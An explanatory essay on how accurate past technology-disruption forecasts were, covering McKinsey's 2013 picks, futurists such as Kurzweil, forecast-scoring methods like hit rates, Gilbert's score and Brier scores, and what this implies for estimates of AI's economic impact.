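# How accurate past technology disruption forecasts were, and what that means for estimates of AI's economic impact

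## What these forecasts contain and how they are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and processes will appear and when, how well they will perform, and how quickly people will adopt them. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to identify militarily important technologies. A committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote an early example, *Toward New Horizons*, for the Army Air Forces in 1945. Private companies began forecasting seriously in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council.

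Some of these forecasts are about disruption, meaning which technologies will change the economy, by what year, and by how many dollars or jobs. Several published between 2008 and 2015 used 2025 as their target date, the year by which a forecast says something will have happened. Their horizons, the number of years between making the forecast and the target date, ranged from 10 to 17 years and have now ended. Consultancies and business forums publish estimates for artificial intelligence that are built in much the same way, so the record of the older forecasts helps show how far to trust the new figures.

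### Who makes them

Consultancies publish the most visible forecasts. For example, the McKinsey Global Institute's 2013 report *Disruptive technologies* names 12 technologies and estimates their combined potential economic impact at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year in 2025.

Government foresight units write for officials and focus less on money. For *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), a contractor to the US National Intelligence Council narrowed 102 candidates to the six most likely to raise or lower American power by 2025: biogerontechnology (the science of slowing ageing), energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and the Internet of Things (physical objects with sensors or controls and a network connection). The report states that its views are not official US positions.

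Business forums survey people in their own networks. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), for example, reports a survey of executives and experts, mostly from information technology, who gave 816 responses on when they expected each of 21 "tipping points" to occur.

Some forecasts come from individual futurists. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, worked through possible nuclear wars in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which the National Research Council counts among the first published uses of rigorous scenario planning. A scenario is a story about one possible future. Its author does not claim that it will happen, so nobody can score it as right or wrong. Later futurists attached dates to their visions, which made scoring possible, though contentious. The council calls a prediction that rests on one expert's intuition a "genius forecast" and considers it especially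 open to bias.

### What they claim

The least specific forecasts are shortlists of technologies expected to matter, which imply that the rest will matter less. Forecasts of dated events are easier to check. For example, 86.5% of the World Economic Forum's respondents expected the first robotic pharmacist in the US by 2025, and 45.2% expected the first AI machine on a corporate board of directors.

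Other claims concern a price or a level of performance. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which happened (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Still other claims concern adoption, which is further removed from the laboratory and here means the share of possible users who use a technology beyond pilot projects. For example, 78.2% of respondents to the forum's survey expected driverless cars to make up 10% of all cars on US roads by 2025.

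Dollar values attract the most attention and are the hardest to check. McKinsey's trillions are a potential impact, the value a technology could create once the barriers that its forecasters regard as removable are gone. The McKinsey Global Institute itself calls the estimate "neither predictive nor comprehensive". It also includes consumer surplus, the benefit buyers receive beyond the price they pay, and most of that never enters GDP. A reader in 2025 could not have looked up the answer in the national accounts. (How consultancies arrive at such sums is a subject of its own.)

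Job numbers have a similar ambiguity. The economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne projected that 47% of US jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. The figure measures exposure, meaning what machines could in principle do, but many readers took it for a forecast of unemployment.

Some forecasts are worded so that no one can check them. The National Intelligence Council wrote that "By 2025 Internet nodes may reside in everyday things". Because of the word "may", nothing that happened by 2025 could have made the claim false. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a forecast is commonly worth little unless its target is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously.

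The forum's 78.2% for driverless cars is a share of respondents, not a probability. If every respondent thought an event was 60% likely by 2025, they could all reasonably choose a date before 2025, and the table would show 100%. The forum's average dates also leave out everyone who answered "never", so if six people out of ten say 2024 and four say never, the published average is 2024.

### How an early error reaches the dollar figure

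These claims depend on one another. A technology has to work before it can get cheap, and it has to get fairly cheap before many people buy it. The money and job effects depend on how many people buy it. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster looks 12 years ahead in a country with 250 million cars and assumes that each driverless car yields a benefit of $1,000 a year.

| Link in the chain | Forecast | Outcome |
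|---|---|---|
| Technology ready for sale | Year 4 | Year 8 |
| Extra price per car | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of all cars converted each year after that | 1.25% | 0.625% |
| Driverless share in year 12 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Benefit per driverless car per year | $1,000 | $800 |
| Total value in year 12 | $25 billion | $5 billion |

The final figure is five times too high, though each mistake behind it is plausible. The technology came four years late, which halved the selling time. The price fell less than the forecaster hoped, and sales ran at half the expected pace. The benefit per car was a fifth lower. If the forecaster had also assumed one lost driving job for every 100 driverless cars, the job forecast would have been 250,000 against an outcome of 62,500, with the whole error coming from the adoption figure.

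The table assumes that adoption rises in a straight line, which can understate the forecast error a delay causes. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, with adoption rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Early on, the number of users may double every year, and at that pace a four-year delay divides the number at the target date by 16.

Errors can also cancel. If the benefit per car had been $4,000, the total would have matched the forecast even though the forecast was wrong about the date, price and adoption. This is a good reason to score each link separately wherever the forecast gives enough detail.

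### Hit rates and their trouble

For predictions that are either true or false, the usual score is the hit rate, the share of checkable predictions that came true as stated. Suppose a futurist publishes 20 predictions. If four are too vague to check and eight of the other 16 come true, the hit rate is 50%.

The flaw in this number came to light in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the United States, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts what followed. Across Finley's published results, 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were right. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that someone who knew no meteorology and always wrote "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

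Finley's forecasts still had some value. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed 23 tornadoes that did occur. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so a person scattering 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect about two hits (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8). To correct for luck, Gilbert subtracted this number from Finley's 28 hits and from the 123 cases with a tornado forecast, a tornado or both. He then divided the first result by the second, which gives (28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216. Someone who always forecasts "no tornado" gets zero. That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another score. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free periods with a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.523.

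The same set of forecasts therefore scores 0.97, 0.52 or 0.22 depending on the measure, and all three calculations are correct. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Meteorologists often use "hit rate" for the share of actual events that a forecaster predicted, as in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research body. By that definition, Finley's hit rate is 55%.

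For a technology forecaster, the equivalent of "no tornado" is a prediction such as "computers will be cheaper in ten years". Suppose one writer makes ten such predictions and nine come true, a hit rate of 90%, while another makes ten daring ones and four come true, a hit rate of 40%. Suppose also that a sensible person with no special knowledge would have got nine of the first set right but only one of the second. Despite the lower hit rate, the second writer has told readers three things they would have missed, while the first has told them nothing new.

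### Baselines, probabilities and quantities

A useful forecast has to beat a baseline, which is a simple rival forecast. Weather forecasters have long worked this way. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a paper in the archive of the US weather agency NOAA, describes comparison with a standard as the usual method. Its examples are climatology (the long-run average) and persistence (tomorrow will be like today). For technology, the natural counterparts are "no change" and "the trend continues".

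Trend extrapolations can be hard to beat, as the chess forecast suggests. They fail when the forces behind the trend change, so a forecaster who sees such a change coming can improve on them. Suppose 5% of households own a device, and that share is rising by one percentage point a year. A consultancy forecasts 30% in five years, the trend gives 10%, and the outcome is 12%. The consultancy was right that growth would speed up, but its forecast was off by 18 percentage points, while the trend was off by 2.

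The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, and 70% and 20% to two that do not, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.18. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the gaps penalizes overconfidence heavily. When an event does not happen, a 95% forecast scores 0.90, while a 60% forecast scores only 0.36.

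The baseline matters for Brier scores too. Forecasting the long-run tornado frequency, 1.8%, in every one of Finley's cases would have given a Brier score of 0.018. Finley's own forecasts, read as 100% or 0%, score 0.034. A score of 0.25 is the wrong baseline for rare events, since both sets of forecasts easily beat it. Most reports on disruptive technology give no probabilities, so the Brier score is useful mainly for forecasting tournaments and some expert surveys.

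The most convenient measure for forecasts of quantities is the ratio of forecast to outcome. The driverless-car forecast of $25 billion, against an outcome of $5 billion, has a ratio of 5. Ratios treat errors in both directions alike, whereas in percentage terms a forecast five times too high is off by 400% and one five times too low by only 80%. The ratios for each step of a forecast also multiply to give the overall ratio, which shows where the error came from. The driverless-car forecast was too high by a factor of 2 for selling time, 2 for the pace of sales and 1.25 for the benefit per car, and 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5. A forecast given as a range also needs a check on its width, since a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome.

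### Which forecasts people remember

All these scores assume a fair sample of forecasts, but the forecasts people still cite are a biased sample. The chess prediction is still cited because it came true, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it an exception among mostly ineffective attempts to forecast AI.

Lists of famous forecasting mistakes make forecasters look too timid, whether or not they are. The National Research Council lists early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet that missed the market, at great cost to IBM, AT&T and Xerox. Every technology on that list succeeded. The list omits people who rightly doubted technologies that failed, because those technologies have been forgotten.

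Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. According to NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, they reason that people who overreact to signals are the most likely to make extreme predictions. Denrell and Fang derive the result from a formal model and find it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*.

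In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters, 50 are careful and 50 are excitable. A boom comes one year in 20. Five of the careful forecasters predict a boom in the years when one comes, and none of them predicts one in other years. Twenty of the excitable forecasters predict a boom every year, whatever the evidence, so their predictions carry no information and are wrong 19 years out of 20. When a boom comes, the press interviews the 25 people who predicted it, and 20 of them are the ones who predict a boom every year. To avoid this bias, evaluators can list every prediction in a document before looking at outcomes, and then score them all.

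### Useful without being accurate

Many forecasters would object that accuracy is the wrong test. The National Research Council takes this view: "Accuracy, although obviously desirable, is not necessarily required for a successful forecast." It judges a forecast by whether decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. A company that starts a sound research programme after reading an overoptimistic forecast about batteries has gained, even if the predicted date was wrong.

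In meteorology, Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) also separates quality, the match between forecasts and events, from value, the benefit that decision makers get from using them. Finley's tornado forecasts show how far the two can differ. Suppose a warning costs $10,000 to act on and saves $100,000 if a tornado comes. Acting on all 100 of Finley's warnings costs $1 million and saves $2.8 million. Always forecasting "no tornado" is more accurate but saves nothing. For a user who would spend $30,000 to act on each warning, however, following Finley's forecasts loses $200,000.

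A claim that a forecast was useful can be tested and found false. Suppose a city cancelled a parking garage in 2015 after reading that driverless cars were near. Showing that the forecast helped would require a record of the city's earlier plans, evidence that the forecast changed them, similar cities that did not act on such forecasts, and a comparison of costs years later. It would also help to know whether a simple trend line would have led to the same decision for less money. Testimonials from satisfied readers are not enough, because readers who were misled seldom send them.

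The council's chapter concludes that technology forecasts have helped decision makers over the past 50 years, but it offers no comparison of this kind. It also attributes enormous losses in its account of IBM, AT&T and Xerox to wrong forecasts, which counts against that conclusion. An inaccurate forecast can still be useful, but showing that a particular one was useful takes separate evidence. Without that evidence, a poor score on dates or dollars still counts against the forecast.

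## Why the same futurist gets very different marks

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to check. Several people, including Kurzweil himself, have checked its predictions, and their scores range from 7% to 94%.

Ray Kurzweil gave himself the two highest scores. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book they came from contained 108 such predictions and that 102 (94%) were right or nearly right. The science journalist John Rennie reports the exchange in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions from the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them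 to come true within a year or two, for a combined 86%. He rated another 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, later repeated the 86% in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the version of that list from when the article appeared, and found 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. But the list differs from the 147 predictions behind the 86%. Wikipedia's editors had paraphrased predictions from several books, and most were for 2019, 20 years ahead instead of ten.

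In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to mark 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people recruited directly marked the predictions more generously than a second group from a volunteering website. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 volunteers.

| Marker | Predictions | What counts as right | Share right |
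|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | True, or expected within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | True, or expected within a few years | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
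| Luu | 59, mostly for 2019 | True as written | 7% |

The score drops most when outsiders mark the 2009 predictions, from 86% to 42% or 30%. The longer horizon lowers it to 24%. Half of that 24% were only "weakly true", so counting only full successes gives 12%, not far from Luu's 7%. This accounting is rough because the markers and the lists change between steps, but it explains most of the gap.

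Luu considers even 12% too high. Averaging the volunteers' marks for each 2019 prediction and rounding to the nearest point on the scale gives only 3 "true" predictions out of 105. But averaging pulls marks towards the middle from both ends, so the same method gives only 32 "false" predictions (30%), although about half of the individual marks were "false". Luu also objects that volunteers skipped predictions as they pleased. That is a real weakness of the 2009 exercise, which by Luu's count collected about three marks per prediction. For 2019, however, the volunteers supplied 86% of all possible marks, and leaving out the four who skipped around made no difference to the totals.

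### Four predictions that can go either way

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "computer displays built into eyeglasses are also used". He marks this correct because Japanese companies were producing such displays and some US Army units had them, and he points out that he never said they would be common. Luu marks it wrong. Pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, when Kurzweil made the prediction, so on his reading it was already true and deserves no credit.

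Kurzweil also predicted that computers with a "high-resolution visual interface" would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He calls this essentially correct, citing e-readers, the iPod nano and a wrist computer. Luu accepts the book-sized computers but marks the whole prediction wrong because it joins its parts with "and", so all of them had to come true. A marker who gave a quarter of a point for each correct size would give a mark between the two.

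Dates matter most for the translating telephone, which lets two people talk in different languages. Kurzweil expected it to be "commonly used" by 2009. He marks the prediction essentially correct, and his main evidence is phone apps from the second half of that year, such as Jibbigo, which translated speech between Spanish and English. His book also contains a near-duplicate prediction that machines translating speech in real time would be "commonly used", which he marks correct, citing the same app. Luu, marking Wikipedia's version of the prediction, calls the technology hopeless in 2010. Yet Luu accepts a later prediction that translation would be much better and in routine use by 2019, while calling that prediction almost meaningless. Whether the translating telephone counts as a hit therefore depends on whether the marker allows ten years' grace.

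Kurzweil defends such leniency about timing with a bet he made in 2002 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. If it happened in 2033, he writes, he would lose the money, but his vision would still be the right one because his critics expect it to take centuries or never happen. That defence is reasonable if the dispute is over whether something is possible at all, but it is a poor one for a forecast meant to guide investment. Kurzweil says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and Rennie notes that anyone who had launched a product in the 1990s that depended on widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

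The fourth case depends on how predictions are counted. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. The passage is a miss if it counts as one prediction but scores 50% if it counts as two, and the part marked true is the one that forecast no change. The total therefore depends on how the marker divides the text. Armstrong found 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and later had volunteers mark 172 separate predictions, while Kurzweil counted 108 and then 147.

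### Luu's other futurists

Kurzweil was one of several futurists Luu graded. To avoid picking people for their results, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were easy to find and old enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of *Visions* (1997) that Luu read, from the beginning to somewhere in the middle. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) scored 10%, the best mark in the group.

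Other futurists did not get a proper mark. John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* and most of Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) were too vague to mark. Luu found only a handful of predictions by the designer Buckminster Fuller, and most of those by Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill concern dates still to come. Luu found no correct predictions among the few by these three that had come due.

Luu found no good record in the sample, so Luu added some from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got four and a half right, or 50%. Luu would give him seven or eight if he got credit for being right about the general direction. Early Microsoft executives, including Bill Gates, impressed Luu most, but their memos gave no dates, so Luu could not score them.

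The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets. He usually waits for someone else to make an extreme claim and bets against it. He narrowly won a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, as the United Kingdom left a month after the deadline. Such bets are a useful check on wild claims, but Caplan's approach is somewhat like always forecasting "no tornado". Luu notes that Caplan's method can never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

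### A kinder verdict on three novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) to answer a common objection, that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. He asked the research firm Arb Research to mark predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and are famous for their stories, not for accurate forecasts.

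Arb searched only the authors' non-fiction. It gathered 475 files, about a third of the total, pulled out every prediction it could find, and hired contractors to help score them. Most predictions had no date, so Arb assigned those the author's average horizon. It also rated each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's figures cover horizons of 30 years or more and leave out predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses. The last column counts all of those as wrong.

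| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate with the third group as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's hits include a 1964 forecast that people in 2014 would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected three-dimensional television in transparent cubes. Heinlein's hits include the forecast that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and calls the overall record "fine". Gavin Leech (2022) is less positive in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, the report on Arb's exercise: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

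### Where the two sides differ

Near misses are a minor part of the disagreement. Luu insists that a near miss is still a miss, but in the table even the harshest treatment of them lowers each author's score by only 4 to 9 percentage points. Luu agrees that the novelists would still score well above the futurists.

How graders treat vague predictions matters more. Arb scored a prediction that something "may well" happen as right, and did the same for a passage about computers in professional sport that consists largely of questions. Luu would have left both out as uncheckable. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table are about what technology could do, are rated as difficult and have a definite date. Of those, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. That is a respectable result, but 25 predictions are a small sample for judging long-range forecasting.

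Marks also depend on how the scorer treats difficulty. Karnofsky gives extra credit for surprising hits. On predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov scored 48%, Clarke 58% and Heinlein 6%. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on these than overall. This could be chance, since they had only 21 and 24 such predictions with a clear outcome, or scorers who already knew the outcome may have found correct predictions more impressive and rated them as harder. Arb lowered Clarke's prediction of instant worldwide contact by satellite from the difficult group to a 3, but Karnofsky thinks it belonged in the difficult group.

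Luu rates difficulty less formally. Kurzweil's supporters excuse his low score because his predictions were bold. Luu replies that the ones that came true were dull, such as that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019 and that cochlear implants would be widely used, when their use was already growing steadily. This is a good point about the hits, but Luu did not sort the misses by boldness, so the reply does not show how Kurzweil did on bold predictions compared with safe ones.

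The remaining disagreement is about what counts as good. Karnofsky concedes he has no numerical benchmark. By "fine" he means roughly what one would expect from a thoughtful person trying something without much effort, and his purpose only requires that long-range prediction not be hopeless. Luu wants to know which methods deserve trust today. A hit rate of 45% at horizons of 30 years or more could meet Karnofsky's standard but not Luu's. Armstrong calls even 30% much better than chance, but when readers asked what the chance rate was, nobody could calculate it.

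No one has marked the same text under both sets of rules, so it is unknown how much of the gap between Asimov's 44% and Kaku's 3% comes from the writers and how much from the marking.

### Does deep knowledge explain the good records?

Luu explains the results by saying that poor forecasters apply one or two big ideas to subjects they know only from conversation. Kurzweil's is that information technology improves exponentially, and Kaku's is the importance of quantum physics. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread faster than they did. Good forecasters, in Luu's view, know one field in detail. Microsoft's executives, for example, foresaw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system, and how their company might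 lose control of it.

Luu's sample cannot show why some forecasters did better than others. Luu took the weak forecasters from a public list and the strong ones from memory, and people remember insiders who turned out to be right. Every measurable record on the public list was poor, so it has no successful group whose methods could be compared with the rest. The forecasts also cover different time horizons, though this matters less than it might seem. Under lenient marking, Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil's ten-year predictions 30% to 42%, while Luu gives Yegge 78% to 89%, though on only nine predictions.

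Some forecasters did badly despite being well informed. Luu gives the example of Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft when the iPhone appeared. Ballmer had information as good as his predecessors' but declared that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book. Kurzweil had worked on speech recognition since 1982, when he founded a company to build a voice-activated typewriter. He wrongly expected the typewriter by 1985 and dictation to produce most text by 2009, though he marks the second prediction partially correct while conceding that it did not happen. Caplan, by contrast, built his record by choosing his bets carefully, which takes judgement but no deep knowledge of the subject.

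Luu also cites psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which reaches a similar conclusion from very different data. Tetlock's best forecasters mostly made forecasts outside their own fields, and did well by closely examining the evidence on each question. This supports the narrower idea that a habit of checking details matters more than expertise. A proper test would give specialists and people with one big theory the same questions with deadlines, then compare their accuracy once the deadlines had passed.

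### A marking procedure that would settle most disputes

Whoever extracts the predictions should work from the original text and finish the list before anyone looks up an outcome. The rule for splitting sentences into predictions has to be fixed in advance. A sensible rule is to give each claim that could fail separately its own line, and to group lines that would come true or fail together. Without the grouping, an author could write a thousand predictions about faster computers and get a thousand points for one trend.

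The same people should then write down what would make each prediction true, such as whether "used" means used by anyone or by ordinary buyers. Predictions for which they cannot say should go into a separate category, and the final report should give its size. Armstrong's volunteers could not decide on slightly more than a tenth of the 2009 predictions. Dropping such cases without saying so inflates the score of an author who is vague about hard subjects, while counting them as misses treats vagueness as error.

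Raters also need to score a forecast's difficulty before they know the outcome. For old predictions, they have to judge from documents of the time, because hindsight makes a correct forecast look either obvious or brilliant. Kurzweil's admirers praise him for foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. IEEE Spectrum points out that the French government had been handing out free terminals since 1981, and that by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. A rater who knew this would call the general idea easy but might still give credit for the scale, since the number of internet users grew from about 2 million in 1990 to 124 million in 2000.

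Several people should mark the outcomes only after that, independently and without knowing who made the predictions. Some of them should know the technology, because a marker who has never heard of a product will call a correct prediction about it false. Armstrong's 34 volunteers typically differed by about one point on the five-point scale, which is enough to turn "weakly true" into "cannot decide". A reader of Armstrong's first exercise suggested also showing half of the markers each prediction in reverse, so that "will be common" becomes "will not be common". If agreement with the two versions adds up to more than 100%, the markers are too easily persuaded.

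Markers can avoid arguing over tolerance by recording the year in which each prediction came true, if it did. They can then report the hit rate at the target date and with two, five and ten years' grace. They should also publish every individual mark so that critics can add them up differently, as Luu did with Armstrong's. Arb also offered $5 for each entry that it changed after a reader's correction.

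Even with all this, people could disagree about what score counts as good. Scoring a baseline forecast on the same claims would narrow that disagreement. For example, a forecast of no change would have been right on both of Kurzweil's claims about roads, while Kurzweil was right on one.

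## Picking the technologies that will matter

Marking a shortlist of technologies fairly takes a definition of "matter" and a look at the rejected technologies as well as the chosen ones.

The McKinsey Global Institute's 2013 report names the technologies its researchers picked and some of those they rejected. They started with more than 100 candidates from academic journals, the business press, venture capital portfolios and interviews with experts, and chose the twelve that met four criteria. A technology had to be advancing rapidly or going through a breakthrough. Its possible effects had to reach many companies, products or people. The economic value at stake had to be large. The effects also had to be potentially disruptive, for example by changing how people work or by moving profits from one group of companies to another.

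Only the first criterion describes how well a technology is doing. Breadth and value describe the size of the activity it could change. Driverless cars do well on both because people spend so much time and money on driving, which would be true even if the cars never worked. None of the four criteria measures how likely a technology is to arrive by 2025. The researchers gave timing as their reason for rejecting several energy technologies, but the criteria do not show how much it counted for the twelve they kept.

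### Seven of McKinsey's twelve

In the table below, a technology counts as large if people and organisations worldwide spent at least $100 billion in 2025 on it and the equipment needed to run it. This threshold is about the lowest figure McKinsey gave for the potential impact of any of the twelve technologies. The second column applies the same threshold to 2013, but more roughly. Sales figures for individual companies come from their accounts, and most of the other figures are estimates by industry bodies, energy agencies and market researchers.

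| Technology | Large in 2013? | Figure for 2025 or the latest year | Large in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet | Yes | Apple alone sold about $210 billion of iPhones | Yes |
| Automation of knowledge work | No | Nvidia sold $115 billion of data-centre equipment, mostly for AI, in the year to January 2025 | Yes |
| Internet of Things | Nearly | About 21 billion connected devices, with sales well over $100 billion | Yes |
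| Cloud computing | Nearly | Amazon's cloud division alone sold about $129 billion | Yes |
| Advanced robotics | No | Industrial robot sales of about $17 billion | No |
| Driverless vehicles | No | Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, ran about 2,500 cars | No |
| Next-generation genomics | No | Illumina, the leading maker of gene sequencers, sold about $4.3 billion | No |
| Energy storage | No | About 20 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars sold, a quarter of new cars | Yes |
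| 3D printing | No | Sales of about $15 billion | No |
| Advanced materials | No | Graphene sales under $2 billion | No |
| Advanced oil and gas recovery | Yes | US crude output of 13.6 million barrels a day, up from 7.5 million in 2013 | Yes |
| Wind and solar power | Yes | About 17% of the world's electricity | Yes |

Seven of the twelve picks pass (58%), but five of those seven were already at or near the threshold in 2013. Apple sold $91 billion of iPhones that year, and US crude output had risen by half in five years, mainly because of shale. Someone who listed the biggest new technologies of 2013 and assumed they would stay big would have got all five. Of the seven picks that were still small in 2013, two became large.

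Energy storage and the automation of knowledge work were both good picks. Choosing energy storage took some foresight, since carmakers sold only about 200,000 plug-in cars in 2013. Choosing the automation of knowledge work probably took more. The evidence at the time included Apple's voice assistant Siri and IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. McKinsey's researchers correctly predicted the kind of work software would take on without knowing what software would do it. They also had some luck with their target date, because the same pick would have looked wrong in 2021.

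Knowledge work passes the test only if revenue from equipment counts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took in about $13 billion in 2025, far less than its suppliers earned from the AI boom. But ChatGPT was widely used, with 800 million weekly users that October.

Anyone who sets the threshold today already knows the outcomes, so it makes sense to try others. At $10 billion in sales, robots and 3D printing pass and genomics probably does too, for a score of nine or ten out of twelve. Driverless cars fail at any plausible threshold. Sales are also a poor measure for anything that gets cheaper quickly. Sequencing a human genome cost several thousand dollars in 2013 and a few hundred by 2025, and regulators approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR in late 2023. Genomics has a stronger case when judged by its use in medicine than by Illumina's sales.

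### What McKinsey turned down

Five technologies nearly made the list: advanced nuclear fission, fusion, carbon sequestration (capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground), advanced water purification and quantum computing. McKinsey's researchers doubted that any of the first four would work at scale and at a reasonable cost by 2025, and they thought it too unclear what quantum computers would be used for and when.

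The 2013 forecast was right about all five technologies. China began commercial operation of a new type of gas-cooled reactor in 2023, but it produces only about 200 megawatts. No fusion plant has sold electricity. The world's carbon capture plants can capture less than 0.2% of annual carbon dioxide emissions. Desalination has grown, mostly through reverse osmosis, which was already the standard method in 2013. Quantum computing companies had combined revenue of roughly $1 billion.

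McKinsey considered a second group of technologies much talked about but not close to being selected: private space flight, LED lighting, wireless charging, flexible displays and 3D displays. None clearly passes the $100 billion bar. Television makers had given up on 3D sets by 2017, and folding phones make up about 2% of phone sales. LED lighting comes closest. LEDs now account for about half of lamp sales, and some market estimates put LED lighting near the bar. McKinsey had expected LEDs to reach many people but to disrupt little outside the lighting industry, which is roughly what happened.

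McKinsey's forecast for private space flight is harder to judge. It expected the industry to be limited to tourism and private satellite launches through 2025. SpaceX, the dominant company, launched about 165 Falcon rockets that year, mostly to carry satellites for its own internet service, Starlink, which had around nine million customers. SpaceX's total sales were about $15 billion, so McKinsey's rejection of the technology still holds up, and "satellite launches" describes most of the flights. But SpaceX has also flown astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA since 2020, which is neither tourism nor a satellite launch, and few readers in 2013 would have guessed that a launch company would become a large internet provider.

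McKinsey's ten correct rejections out of ten are weak evidence of skill, because most technologies never reach $100 billion in sales and rejecting everything would also have scored ten out of ten. Gilbert's score, which he devised for Finley's tornado forecasts, corrects for luck. Excluding the five technologies that were already large, McKinsey named 17 candidates and picked seven, including the only two that became large. Seven random picks would have included 0.8 of those two on average, so McKinsey's score is (2 − 0.8) ÷ (7 − 0.8), or 0.19. The score rises to 0.27 if we add the roughly 80 rejected candidates that McKinsey did not name and assume that they all stayed small. Finley scored 0.22. McKinsey's score is very uncertain because it rests on only two hits, but it suggests some skill at spotting technologies before they become large, even though five of the seven picks were false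 alarms.

### What the list left out

Scoring only the technologies that the researchers picked or explicitly rejected leaves out those they never mentioned. A technology could reasonably count as an omission if its worldwide sales were below $10 billion in 2013 and reached $100 billion by 2025, and it doesn't fit under any of the twelve headings.

New diabetes and obesity drugs, such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, come closest. Sales of drugs in their class rose from under $3 billion in 2013 to roughly $70 billion in 2025. Streaming video may meet the bar on sales, since Netflix alone grew from $4.4 billion to $45 billion, but it arguably belongs under cloud computing because Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud. Pfizer and Moderna sold more than $50 billion of messenger RNA vaccines in 2022 and a small fraction of that in 2025. These vaccines may have mattered more than anything else in medicine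 during the period, but checking only the target year would miss them.

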